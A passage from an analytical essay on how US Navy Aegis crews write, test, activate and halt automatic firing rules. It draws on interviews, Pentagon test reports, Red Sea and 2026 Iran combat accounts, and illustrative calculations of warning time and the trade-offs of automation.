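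On this reading, a casualty can happen in any mode. A destroyer that lost one of its three illuminator radars would have a casualty and could guide fewer missiles at once. It should still wait for a person before firing under a Semi-Auto statement, and still fire without one under an Auto-Special statement. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* has a separate term for ships in this state, "reduced capability configurations", and requires manuals to describe what each configuration can still do.

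Aegis does respond automatically to equipment casualties, which may have added to the confusion. According to *Fire Control Systems*, the chapter from the old Navy training manual, built-in tests monitor the equipment continuously. When they detect a failure, the system reconfigures itself to use backup equipment so that the ship's defenses keep working. The manual describes a change of equipment and mentions no change in who may fire, but someone who heard a brief description might think there is a mode in which a damaged ship defends itself.

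The manual also leaves open whether a backup that takes over after C&D fails would start with the same doctrine active. If it starts with none, a ship under attack could drop from Auto-Special to manual, and the crew might not notice at once. If it restores everything, the computer could resume firing on its own just after a fault, before anyone has checked that its tracks are still correct. The public descriptions do not show which design the Navy adopted, or whether newer versions of Aegis differ.

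Singer's version has some merit. The specification is generic and does not mention Aegis, so it cannot show that Aegis lacks a mode of its own called "casualty". The Navy classifies much of what the system does and might well keep a last-resort mode out of an interview with a visiting author. Such a mode could also be useful. If smoke or an explosion drove the watch from the combat information center, the crew might want the computer to go on defending the ship without them. But a hit that stopped the operators from working could easily damage the radar or the computers too, and that would be a bad time to give the computer more freedom.

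A captain could get most of what Singer describes from Auto-Special. Galluch said that if "World War III" began, he would have his doctrine statements grouped so that one button activated them all. If enough of them were Auto-Special, the ship would defend itself against a wide range of attacks without anyone approving the shots.

This package would let the ship fire only at tracks that met the conditions the captain had set, so an attacker that met none of them, such as a slow drone, could still get through. Singer's casualty mode, as he describes it, has no such limit, because the computer itself determines what is best for the ship. If this mode exists, Aegis can fire at targets that no rule approved by the captain covers, which would be a much larger grant of authority than Auto-Special. Singer's description is very weak evidence for such a large claim.

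The most likely explanation is that Singer, or someone he relied on, mistook a condition of the equipment for a mode of engagement. The evidence for the naval meaning of "casualty" is strong, but the evidence that Aegis has no mode of that name is weaker, because it rests mainly on Scharre's list and on a specification for combat systems in general. An Aegis operator's manual would probably settle the question, but the Navy has not released one that does.

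## Who writes, tests and approves the rules before a ship needs them?

An Aegis ship's crew writes the doctrine statements it will fight with. Captain Galluch told Scharre that the ship's doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, starts work months before a deployment. The board considers the missions it expects, intelligence assessments and information about the region, then recommends a set of statements to the captain, who decides whether to approve them.

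The region affects both what the ship may have to shoot down and what it must avoid hitting. Scharre suggests that a destroyer in the Western Pacific might carry different doctrine statements from one in the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. Civilian traffic also differs, so a rule that would be harmless in empty ocean might endanger civilian aircraft on a busy air route.

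It is not public whether the board writes its doctrine statements from scratch. *Fighting Doctrine*, an old slide from the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School (SWOS), divides the Navy's broader guidance into manuals that apply to a whole class of ship and "battle orders" that each captain writes. Doctrine statements may well follow the same pattern, with each ship adjusting a shared set. If so, a mistake in the shared set could affect many ships, unlike a mistake by one ship's board.

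Grouping the statements into saturation and non-saturation packages saves time in a fight and makes testing manageable. A ship with 20 statements has 190 pairs that might overlap, and more than a million combinations of statements switched on and off. A crew can't test every combination, but it can test the few packages it expects to use. A captain who improvises a different combination during an attack may be using one that nobody has tested.

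### Who may switch the rules on

An approved statement must still be activated. The captain makes that decision unless the ship's official written orders delegate it in advance to the tactical action officer (TAO). Without such an order, a TAO would presumably have to reach the captain first or fight in manual mode.

Captains also use their battle orders to limit the TAO's other powers. *Battle Orders*, a set of undated SWOS course slides, advises captains to specify how much latitude the TAO has in releasing weapons. It also recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses, which help a crew ready its weapons when peace turns suddenly into combat. Doctrine statements serve the same purpose, though the slides do not mention them.

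According to SWOS, in the late 1980s some captains had no written orders of this kind, some had a single page on fighting and winning, and others had book-length instructions. The Navy began to put more weight on these orders after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors. It then directed captains to draft battle orders in a common format.

On the public evidence, a captain could approve a rule for automatic fire that no more senior officer has read. The school looked over a new captain's battle orders, and a training group later checked that the ship had them and that the crew followed them. But SWOS notes that the captain's superiors did not always review them. It expected the most thorough review to come from the ship's own "War Council" and watch teams, who are the captain's subordinates. Scharre mentions no approval of doctrine statements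 by anyone above the captain. The SWOS slides are old, and the Navy may have tightened the process since.

The argument for trusting captains with the rules is their experience. Galluch had served for 18 years, including on three other Aegis ships, when he took command of the destroyer USS Ramage. Predelegation weakens this argument somewhat, because the TAO who activates the rules will usually have much less experience than the captain. But the captain can still use the written order to set limits beforehand, when there is time to think about them.

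### Testing against real traffic

According to Galluch, the crew's first task when the ship reaches its operating area is to test its weapons doctrine. The crew disables the weapons with a hardware switch, activates the doctrine statements, and watches whether anything in the area, such as an airliner or a patrol aircraft, would cause the ship to fire. If something would, the crew can correct the rule before it becomes dangerous.

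The crew could not do all of this at home, because local traffic and radar conditions matter. Rear Admiral Wilson Marks told Navy Times that the Red Sea is one of the hardest places in the world for radar (*US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks*, 2024). The time of day can also affect Aegis there. Commander Jeremy Robertson, captain of the destroyer USS Carney, mentioned differences between mornings and evenings to Fabey (*US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*). A package that passes a two-hour test in the morning might therefore behave differently in the evening.

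A longer test gives more assurance, but how much? Suppose the crew leaves a package active for three days with the weapons disabled, and none of the 3,000 harmless tracks that pass would have drawn fire. If each track has a chance *p* of meeting the firing conditions, the chance of this clean result is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This is below 5 percent whenever *p* is more than about 1 in 1,000, so the crew can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the captain arms the package for an hour with 40 harmless tracks nearby, the chance of firing on at least one of them could be as high as 4 percent. If he leaves it armed for a month at the same rate of traffic as in the test, the ship could fire on as many as 30 harmless tracks. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a well-tested package is safer when the captain activates it only briefly. Galluch's habit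 of sailing for months with no active doctrine fits this reasoning.

The calculation is also too optimistic. It treats each track as independent, but many will be the same airliners flying the same routes each day. It also assumes that traffic during a fight resembles traffic during the test. In wartime, friendly fighters may come back low, fast and with damaged transponders, but peacetime traffic will include few examples of this.

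Live traffic also does little to reveal the opposite error, a rule that doesn't trigger fire on a real attacker, because nobody is attacking during the test. To find that error, the crew needs simulated or live targets. *Fire Control Systems*, the old training manual, lists a combat training system among the main elements of Aegis, and that system could presumably supply simulated tracks. But simulated missiles fly the way their programmers expect, so a rule could pass every run and still fail against an enemy who attacks differently.

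### What the Pentagon's testers have found

A good rule also depends on a working radar, computer and display. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, publishes unclassified summaries of its findings on this equipment. The summaries for fiscal 2017 and for 2023 to 2025 do not mention doctrine statements, so they are evidence only about the equipment that applies the rules.

| Fiscal year | Some of the tests | Some of the problems |
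|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A demonstration against a stream of supersonic sea-skimming targets; tracking of crewed aircraft | A target failure and a fault aboard ship spoiled another test; operator consoles were unstable |
| 2023 | Live missile shots at stand-ins for anti-ship missiles; live fire at a drone | Radar problems stopped the crew of USS Preble from completing a test |
| 2024 | Simulated missile engagements; a ballistic missile test with a simulated interceptor | Radar and Aegis problems cost the testers much of their data on Baseline 10 |
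| 2025 | Tracking exercises on USS Chosin, partly over a network shared with another ship | Aegis and the network both performed poorly in places; faults in the ship's machinery shortened the test |

The fiscal 2017 findings matter most for saturation doctrine. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for that year reports that Aegis did about as well as it had historically against fairly easy missile attacks, but that more realistic raids exposed "multiple challenges". Software changes the Navy had made to deal with certain difficult threats were ineffective in developmental tests.

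DOT&E also concluded that it could not determine how well Aegis cruisers and destroyers defend themselves without an Aegis-equipped self-defense test ship. Such a ship has no crew aboard during the dangerous part of a test, so targets can fly at it in ways that would be too dangerous for a crewed destroyer. The Secretary of Defense directed the Navy to buy equipment for one, but the Navy removed the funding. The Navy has since put much of its effort into a simulation called the Combat System Test Bed. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E warned that the version for Baseline 9 ships could not assess self-defense from start to finish. The public reports therefore describe no full test of the kind of attack for which crews write saturation doctrine.

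In fiscal 2024, DOT&E still lacked enough data to judge the effectiveness of Baseline 9's newer versions or Baseline 10. A year later it still lacked enough data on both, and expected the Navy to finish testing the Baseline 9 versions in fiscal 2027 and Baseline 10 in fiscal 2028. It had also found one version, Capability Package 22-1, "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and poor availability. It put its view of that version's effectiveness in a classified report.

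The displays have been a recurring weakness. DOT&E reported unstable consoles in 2017 and raised concerns about the display system's hardware and software in each of the three later reports. This weakness is serious on a ship with active doctrine because the crew supervising automatic fire depends on those screens to notice a mistake.

Cybersecurity testing has been delayed for years. In 2017 the Navy and DOT&E canceled a test of one Baseline 9 version because they did not expect fixes for earlier, classified deficiencies until the next upgrade. In fiscal 2023 the Navy planned to test Capability Package 22-1 in spring 2024, but it later moved the test to fiscal 2025 and then to fiscal 2026. An intruder who could alter a doctrine statement or a track's identity might make a ship fire at the wrong object or ignore a missile. The public reports do not indicate whether the known deficiencies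 would allow this.

Combat since 2023 has provided evidence that was missing from the tests. US forces had shot down 480 Houthi drones by January 2025, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025). Aircraft shot down some of these, and the total does not show how often ships' crews relied on doctrine. DOT&E's complaint of "insufficient data" is that nobody has measured Aegis's performance well enough, especially against hard raids. It is not a finding that Aegis does not work.

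### Changing the system during a war

The Red Sea fighting also forced the Navy to revise how it used Aegis while ships were deployed. After Carney shot down three missiles in October 2023, the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics for surface ships, set up a round-the-clock watch to help crews. Marks, its commander, described the process to Navy Times. Each ship sent in a "storyboard" of the engagement as its crew had seen it, along with data from its radars and combat system. Analysts from the Navy, Johns Hopkins and Lockheed Martin studied the data and advised the crews on tactics, enemy behavior and how to configure their systems, while engineers looked for software faults to fix.

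The Navy had used this loop 55 times in 15 months by late January 2025, or about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). Navy officials said it took about 48 hours to handle the data from an engagement, not counting the time to write and install new software. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defense, quotes Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who led the Navy's surface forces, as saying that retrieving and analyzing the data took about 40 days at first. Another officer had said the previous August that the time fell from 55 days to 72 hours, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education*. The exact reduction is uncertain, but both accounts put it at more than a month.

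No public account of the loop mentions doctrine statements, so it is unclear whether the crews changed theirs as a result. The accounts describe radar settings, tactics and software, and Marks declined to discuss the software changes for security reasons.

It is very likely that crews revised radar doctrine and fairly likely that they revised some weapons doctrine, but both are inferences. Some doctrine statements govern the radar, so a crew that retuned its radar may have done so by editing one. Marks also spoke of tailoring the systems to the current enemy, for example by focusing on "certain speed characteristics". A crew whose rule ignored slow drones could lower the rule's minimum speed without waiting for new software. Marks described the necessary changes to tactics and procedures as "in the margins", which is some reason to doubt that crews rewrote whole packages.

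Quick changes leave less time for the process Galluch described. In the six to nine hours before USS Stockdale came under attack in November 2024, its crew used analysis from shore at least three times to adjust the radar and tactics, a senior commander told Defense One. If any of those adjustments changed a firing rule, the crew had at most a few hours to test it against local traffic. It is unclear from public accounts whether the doctrine review board must meet again in such a case or the captain can approve the change without it.

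New software can also change the effect of an old rule. If an update helps the radar follow small, slow objects that it used to lose, the new tracks may meet a statement's conditions even though nobody has edited the statement. The crew would then need to repeat at least some of its tests.

The Navy tests updates before it sends them out. The Abraham Lincoln carrier strike group tried one set of changes before ships in the Middle East received it, according to Marks. In a sponsored post, Lockheed Martin (2025), the system's manufacturer, claims that it and the Navy went from a need to a certified update "in a matter of days", and that crews in the Red Sea installed such updates themselves. A more promising safeguard is the Aegis Virtual Twin, a copy of the combat system that can run new software in the background on a ship's live sensor data. Engineers could use it to check whether an update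 would change which tracks the ship fires at under an existing statement. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance notes that it is unknown how much the twin has been used in the Red Sea.

In April 2026, during the US war with Iran, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson said the Navy was delivering fixes to deployed ships faster than before (Taylor, 2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*). He gave defenses against drones as his main example and credited automated testing for much of the speed. Dickinson's office is responsible for these systems, so an independent check would be valuable. In 2017, DOT&E urged the Navy to finish operational testing of each version before ships deployed with it, and the newer reports show that the Navy still does not do this.

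Speed also makes a ship depend on its link to shore. Sam Tangredi, a professor at the Naval War College, warned that a captain's technology might fail when he needs it, and that he should already know what he will do then. A crew therefore needs to be able to revise and test its own doctrine when the analysts in San Diego and Dahlgren cannot reach it.

### Training for the work

The schools now teach the lessons of the Red Sea, though public sources describe training in how to stand watch far more than in how to write rules. By February 2024 the Navy was using the new radar advice and tactics in exercises before deployment, according to Navy Times' *US Navy updating tactics for sensors, weapons based on Houthi attacks* (2024). A review board would be working at around the same stage, so it could use what the crew learned in those exercises.

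Surface Warfare Magazine's *SNA 2026 Issue* (2026), a Navy publication, describes a simulated combat information center at the school for operations specialists, the enlisted sailors who follow radar contacts. Students spend their last three days there working through scenarios drawn from public accounts of the Red Sea, and they must pass the final scenario to graduate. Chance Clark, a former student, later supervised the identification of air contacts aboard USS Spruance during a real engagement. He credited the simulator and constant practice aboard ship with giving him "muscle memory".

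That is useful preparation for identifying tracks, but members of a review board have to imagine, months ahead and without time pressure, which harmless aircraft might look like a missile. The most likely place to learn to do this is the new Surface Advanced Warfighting School in San Diego, which brings together the courses for the Navy's tactics instructors. Some of these instructors helped Carney's crew from shore. The magazine does not say whether their courses cover doctrine statements.

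## How does a captain decide how much to automate?

Once a crew has written and tested its doctrine statements, the captain decides which ones to activate and when. If the computer has to wait for a person, a missile may hit the ship before anyone fires at it, but a computer that fires by itself may fire at an airliner or a friendly jet that a person would have spared. Captain Galluch told Scharre that commanding officers are "constantly balancing" their readiness to fire against the chance of firing by accident.

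The Navy has published no formula for this balance, but a simple one helps to show what matters. Suppose a captain is choosing between Auto-Special and a setting in which a person must approve each shot. For a track that meets the statement's conditions, Auto-Special is the better choice if

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *r* × *W*

The left side is the benefit of not waiting. *p* is the chance that the track is a real attacker, *q* is the added chance of a hit if the computer waits for a person, and *H* is the harm a hit would do. The right side is the drawback of not waiting. *r* is the chance that a person would have held fire on a harmless track, and *W* is the harm of shooting at it.

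The right choice for the same ship under the same rule can reverse within an hour, as an example with invented values illustrates. An airliner can carry about as many people as a destroyer, so let *H* and *W* be equal. On a quiet day near an air route, perhaps only 1 in 100 tracks that meet the conditions is an attacker (*p* = 0.01). The crew could stop almost any single missile without Auto-Special (*q* = 0.05) and would recognize nine out of ten harmless tracks (*r* = 0.9). The expected harm from Auto-Special is then almost 1,800 times the expected benefit. In a mass attack, *p* might be 0.95, *q* 0.6 and *r* only 0.3, because the crew has little time to check tracks. The expected benefit is then about 38 times the expected harm.

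The case for human approval depends heavily on *r*, which no public source measures for Aegis crews. If hurried operators approve whatever the computer prompts them to, *r* is close to zero, and their approval adds delay but little protection. *W* should arguably count for more than *H*, because sailors have accepted some danger and airline passengers have not, and because shooting down another country's aircraft might start a war. But losing a destroyer may expose the carrier it was protecting.

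### The time budget

Warning time mainly affects *q*. A ship's radar normally can't see a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon, at a distance in kilometers of

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in meters. The 4.12 allows for the way normal air bends radar waves slightly downward. With a radar 15 meters up and a missile at 5 meters, the distance is about 25 km. A missile flying at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers it in about 84 seconds. One flying at 900 meters per second takes 28.

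Assume that each engagement takes, from detection to launch, 40 seconds in manual, 20 in Semi-Auto and 5 in Auto-Special. These times roughly fit the demonstration at Dahlgren, but they are assumptions, not Navy figures. Auto SM presumably falls between Semi-Auto and Auto-Special.

The interceptor also needs time to fly, and the missile keeps approaching during that time. If the interceptor averages 900 meters per second and has to meet the missile at least 2 km from the ship, the ship must launch while the slow missile is still at least 2.7 km away, or the fast one at least 4 km away. This leaves a launch window of 75 seconds against the slow missile and 23.5 seconds against the fast one. The number of missiles the ship can engage one after another is the window divided by the time per engagement, rounded down.

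The table compares one missile with four that cross the horizon together. It assumes that every interceptor hits.

| Setting | One slow missile | Four slow missiles | One fast missile | Four fast missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 40 seconds each | Stopped 10 km away | 1 stopped | Not stopped | None stopped |
| Semi-Auto, 20 seconds each | Stopped 14 km away | 3 stopped | Stopped 4 km away | 1 stopped |
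| Auto-Special, 5 seconds each | Stopped 18 km away | 4 stopped | Stopped 10 km away | 4 stopped |

Against a single slow missile, the crew can keep full manual control and still survive, but they have time to fire only one interceptor. If the first interceptor missed, they would have time to fire one more in Semi-Auto or up to four more in Auto-Special. Against four fast missiles, at least three would hit the ship in every setting except Auto-Special. Auto-Special can stop all four, but a fifth would get through.

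In Semi-Auto, the crew has 3.5 seconds to spare against the fast missile, so an operator who hesitated for four seconds would lose the ship's only chance to intercept it. The 20 seconds don't include any time for identifying the track.

The calculation also underestimates the ship's defenses in other ways. A real crew could start one engagement before finishing another, and Aegis can guide several interceptors at once. The ship also has decoys and a Phalanx gun for anything that gets past its missiles. So the figures are most useful for comparing the settings, and are a poor guide to how many missiles a destroyer could survive.

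The 25 km figure is also uncertain. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* describes 20 live-fire exercises in which the range at which the SPY-1 radar established a firm track varied by a factor of three to four with the environment. If bad conditions cut the range against a sea-skimmer to a third, the launch window would shrink to 19 seconds for the slow missile and just under 5 for the fast one. On the assumptions above, Semi-Auto would then be a second too late for the slow missile, and Auto-Special slightly too late for the fast one. Other conditions help the ship, because layers of air near the surface can carry radar waves around the curve of the Earth and reveal a sea-skimmer tens of miles beyond the normal horizon.

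A captain who chooses a setting without knowing the day's conditions could therefore be wrong in either direction. According to Filipoff, Johns Hopkins engineers listed choosing missile doctrine among the decisions that the environment affects, and the Navy tested small weather rockets and helicopter sensors that could measure environmental conditions. Two years after the October 2016 missile attacks on US ships in the Red Sea, he could find almost none of these tools in the fleet. The Navy did update its Aegis and radar doctrine after those attacks to allow for conditions it had never observed in a real engagement.

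### Warning from beyond the horizon

An aircraft's radar is high enough to detect a sea-skimming missile long before the ship can. If an aircraft gives the ship a usable track at 75 km instead of 25, the launch window grows to 241 seconds against the slow missile and 79 against the fast one. A crew in manual could then engage six slow missiles in turn, or one fast one, and a crew in Semi-Auto could engage three fast ones. Earlier warning can therefore reduce the need to let the computer fire by itself.

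To get the full benefit, the ship needs a track accurate enough to guide an interceptor, and an interceptor that can find a target the ship cannot see. The SM-6, which has its own radar seeker, is better suited to this than missiles that depend on the ship's illuminators. If the aircraft can provide only a rough position, the ship still has to wait for the missile to come over the horizon. But the crew gains 55 seconds of notice against the fast missile and almost three minutes against the slow one, which they can use to identify the track and decide which doctrine to activate.

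The Navy used aircraft this way in the Red Sea. Osborn's *Ocean Warrior Defenses* reports that the commander of Carrier Strike Group 2 valued fighters in 2024 as airborne sensors that helped ships see and track incoming missiles and drones. Fighters also did some of the shooting. Captain Marvin Scott, who led the air wing of the carrier Dwight D. Eisenhower, told Janes that ships' missiles at first handled most of the defense against drones, and that aircraft later took some of the pressure off the ships.

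But these aircraft also have to come home, often low on fuel and sometimes in the middle of an attack. A mislabeled track or a loose rule could lead the ship to fire on one of them, as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024. Friendly aircraft therefore reduce the need for automatic fire but also make it more dangerous, which is a fairly strong reason to keep a person in the loop when fighters are nearby and time allows.

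### Traffic, tired crews and missile stocks

Traffic lowers *p*, because more of the tracks that meet a rule's conditions will be harmless. How much it lowers *p* depends on the type of threat. An active-duty officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile from Yemen was easy to recognize by its origin and speed, but that "all these drones just act like airplanes". Drones are also slow enough that the crew usually has time to look at them. These differences favor a more automatic statement for fast missiles than for drones, although a friendly fighter returning low and fast can look like a missile.

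A heavy workload, by contrast, mostly strengthens the case for Auto-Special, because a busy or exhausted watch takes longer to fire, which raises *q*, and checks less carefully, which lowers *r*. Galluch told Scharre that with 10 or 12 people on watch, "you can miss things coming in." His example was a ship that is controlling fighters, fighting small patrol boats and launching its helicopter when cruise missiles arrive from several directions.

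However, tired people also mislabel tracks, and the computer applies its rules to whatever labels they enter. A captain who switches to automatic fire because the crew is worn out may be relying on identifications that the same crew made an hour earlier. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that it was "a miracle" if the same team stayed together from basic training through deployment, and that ships' systems regularly went down. In *Operations in the Red Sea* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Rear Admiral Fred Pyle, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, said the Navy was trying out rings that measure sailors' sleep and stress, to help judge who was fit to take the watch.

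A ship carries a limited number of missiles, so every shot, even a correct one, leaves fewer for later attacks. Pyle said that the Navy had used about a billion dollars' worth of munitions since the previous October, and he accepted the complaint that it was firing million-dollar missiles at hundred-thousand-dollar drones. The Navy also had no routine way to reload a ship's launch cells at sea. Under a statement set to fire two missiles at each track, a raid of 20 cheap drones would use up 40 missiles, perhaps just before a more serious attack. An officer who approves each shot can save missiles by choosing the gun, leaving a drone to a fighter, or using jamming and decoys. Pyle said that he and his successors would have to get more comfortable with jamming and decoys.

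Saving missiles leaves a captain less time to react. Tom Karako, interviewing Pyle, pointed out that letting a threat come closer in order to kill it cheaply requires a captain to tolerate more risk. Pyle replied that the crew's safety came first. He also said the purpose of shooting early was "decision space", meaning time to try something else if the first shot fails. If the ship waits to use a gun at 2 km, a missile flying at 300 meters per second is less than seven seconds from impact. A captain who wants to save interceptors may therefore end up with more automation in the last few seconds, even if people make every decision before that.

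### Galluch's practice

Galluch's answer was to leave automation off until he needed it. He could spend months in the Persian Gulf with no active doctrine because it was "set up and tested and ready to go". He told Scharre that a captain should not have weapons doctrine active unless he expects a fight. He thought manual control works well against one or two threats, which roughly matches the time budget for slow missiles. He wanted a person in the loop as much as possible, and reserved Auto-Special for a "kill or be killed" attack too big for the watch to handle.

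This practice fits the formula, because *p* is close to zero in peacetime, so automatic fire offers almost no benefit. Leaving doctrine off has little downside if the crew can activate it in time, and Galluch said that activation takes seconds.

Whether the crew has those seconds depends on the speed of the missiles. Suppose the four fast missiles from the table surprise a ship with no active doctrine. The crew takes 10 seconds to recognize the attack and 5 to activate Auto-Special, which then takes its usual 5 to fire. The first interceptor leaves 20 seconds after detection, and the ship stops one missile instead of four. Against four slow missiles, the same delay does no harm, because the last interceptor leaves after 35 seconds and the window is 75 seconds.

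So Galluch's practice is safe against slow missiles but risky against fast ones, unless the captain knows that an attack is likely. The captain must use intelligence and a sense of the situation to decide when "months with no active doctrine" should end, and can be wrong. The jet that hit USS Stark in 1987 came from Iraq, but the crew had most expected to fight another country.

### What combat has revealed

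Galluch was describing deployments on which a ship might never fire a missile. In the Red Sea, some crews expected an attack every day for months. Pyle said ships there operated within range of enemy weapons, had to be ready to engage "on a moment's notice", and had to get it right every time, sometimes at night among merchant ships. In Good Morning America's *What it's like aboard a US warship on the front lines*, an officer aboard the destroyer USS Gravely said the watch had minutes, and sometimes only seconds, to react.

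The engagements varied widely in pace. In October 2023, USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles (three in early reports) over ten hours, according to a U.S. Navy account. That averages about one object every half hour, which a crew could handle manually, but some may have come close together. The Navy has not published a minute-by-minute timeline. One of Carney's gun technicians said the crew had until then only trained for such a fight.

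Gravely had a much closer call in January 2024, when a Houthi missile came within a nautical mile before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). At 300 meters per second, the missile was about six seconds from impact. It is not public whether the gun fired automatically or what setting the ship was using for its own missiles.

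The hardest threat for Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, was the anti-ship ballistic missile. It arrives from high up, so the horizon calculation does not apply, but it is so fast that his crew had "mere seconds" to respond, according to Task & Purpose. Robertson said he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers, his watch teams and the systems that detect the missile. This suggests that he had delegated a good deal of authority to his officers, but it doesn't show how much he had delegated to the computer.

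One small hint about the human role comes from the reporter Ziezulewicz, who writes that watchstanders might flag an incoming Houthi missile and "approve firing orders", which would put a person in the loop. But he is describing the room in general, not a particular shot. None of the officers he interviewed named an engagement mode, and neither did Pyle.

Less is public about the war with Iran in 2026. The destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. fought off scores of Iranian missiles and drones during 40 days of combat (Hlad, 2026, *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*). President Trump claimed that Iran had fired 101 missiles at one American carrier and that US forces had shot down every one (quoted in Osborn, 2026, *U.S. Navy Ship Defenses*). His statement does not establish how many arrived at once. The escorts probably needed saturation doctrine if most came in a few large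 salvos, but the crews could have approved each shot if the missiles came a few at a time over several weeks.

Even the results are disputed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed in September that its ballistic missiles had struck two US destroyers, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026). US Central Command had denied an earlier Iranian claim to have hit a US warship in the Strait of Hormuz.

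The mode crews used in these engagements is not public for either war. Ships very likely had some engagement doctrine active at least part of the time, because they expected a fight, which was Galluch's condition, and because ballistic missiles left so little time. It is much less clear whether any used Auto-Special. A destroyer facing a few slow drones a day had little need for it, but one facing several ballistic missiles at once may have had no good alternative. The Navy's defenses could have succeeded with or without Auto-Special, so their success isn't evidence that automatic fire works or that crews can do without it.

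### A wargame on the same choice

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave national security experts a similar choice in a Stanford wargame. The first version of the study had 107 experts in 21 teams, and a later one had 214 in 48. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, in which Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group. The carrier group has a new AI system that can run all its ships' defenses, and its commander wants permission to use it. According to the briefing, full autonomy would raise combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent because the system can engage targets faster.

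Each team's orders included how much to automate the defenses, with three options that correspond loosely to Aegis modes. In "auto-fire" (Auto-Special), the AI chooses the target and fires. In "manual firing control" (Semi-Auto or Auto SM), the AI chooses the target and a person decides whether to fire. In the third option (manual), people make both decisions.

The published figures do not show how often the experts chose manual firing control. Lamparth and colleagues were mainly testing whether language models could stand in for human players, so they report how the models differed from the experts. Compared with the experts, GPT-4 chose manual firing control more often, and the older GPT-3.5 chose auto-fire more often. Even a published rate for the experts would need careful interpretation, because teams could select several orders at once and might want auto-fire in some conditions and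 manual firing control in others.

The researchers also varied the system's accuracy. Some teams learned that it assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time, and others 95 to 99 percent. According to the formula above, this difference should matter a great deal. But in the first version of the study, accuracy had no statistically clear effect on the experts' choices, though there was a tendency toward one, and the crew's level of training had no effect. With only 21 teams, the study could have missed any effect that wasn't large, so this is weak evidence that experts ignore accuracy.

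The game is even weaker evidence about captains. The players took the roles of senior officials in Washington, had time to discuss their answer, and were considering a fictional system that selects targets in ways its crew did not specify. The game also does not test which choice is safer. Whatever a team had recommended, the researchers told it in the second round that a destroyer using the system had fired on the militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen.

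## Can the crew stop an engagement that the computer has begun?

An Aegis crew can stop the computer by leaving doctrine inactive, keeping the weapons cut off from power, ordering a halt before launch, or destroying the missile in flight. The first two are the most dependable. The other two work only if someone notices in time that the computer is wrong.

The simplest of the four is to leave doctrine inactive, as Captain Galluch normally did. A crew can presumably deactivate a statement as quickly as they activate it. Deactivating it should prevent new engagements, but may not cancel one already under way.

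### The Fire Inhibit Switch

The Fire Inhibit Switch (FIS) is a key-operated switch that controls whether firing voltage can reach the ship's weapons. Inserting the key turns on a red light, and the weapons remain disabled. Turning the key to the right changes the light to green, and the weapons are live. While the light is red or the key is out, Galluch told Scharre, "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick". Because the switch works on the hardware, it should still prevent firing even if a doctrine statement is badly written or the software is faulty.

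During the demonstration at Dahlgren, the tactical action officer (TAO) kept the key at red even after the team had activated Auto-Special. Galluch ordered the key turned to green only when a simulated threat was on the screen. The computer fired, and the TAO immediately turned the key back to red. Scharre, who had expected the sailors to sit back and watch, concluded that they respected the automation but did not trust it.

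Montgomery argues that this switch turns Aegis from a system with a person on the loop into one with a person in the loop. That is a fair description of the demonstration, because only one track was on the screen and turning the key amounted to approving that shot. With ten tracks on the screen, turning the key approves any shot the computer takes while the light is green. The computer may fire at any track that meets an active Auto-Special statement, including one that appeared after the TAO turned the key.

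### Halting the launch or destroying the missile

Once the key is at green, the crew's next chance to intervene is before launch. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that a person can halt an engagement under Auto-Special, but does not describe the control or order that does this. In a raid, an order to hold fire on a single track would be far more useful than one that stopped every engagement, but it is unclear which of these Aegis offers.

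The crew might also be able to stop an engagement by changing the track's identity. According to CSET, sailors can still identify tracks by hand while the system is in an autonomous mode. If a watchstander relabeled a returning fighter as a friend, the fighter should no longer meet a rule that covers only unknown and hostile tracks. It is not public whether this would cancel an engagement that the computer has already begun.

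In Auto-Special, all of this has to happen in the few seconds between a track meeting the rule and the missile launching. The crew may have more time to stop the engagement after launch. In the last run at Dahlgren, Galluch let the computer fire and then ordered the team to abort. A sailor pushed a button, and a few seconds later the simulated missile disappeared from the radar.

How useful the abort is depends on the range. Suppose a friendly fighter is flying toward the ship at 480 knots, the interceptor averages 900 meters per second, and an abort takes three seconds to work. If the fighter is 40 nautical miles away at launch, the crew has about a minute to recognize the mistake and push the button. At 10 miles the crew has 13 seconds, and at 3 miles less than two. If the rule calls for two missiles at each track, the crew has to destroy both missiles.

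These figures are optimistic because the sailors at Dahlgren were waiting for the order to abort. A real crew first has to realize that something is wrong. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. When USS Gettysburg shot down the American F/A-18, commanders saw the danger too late to make that call, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### The same handling in a saturation attack

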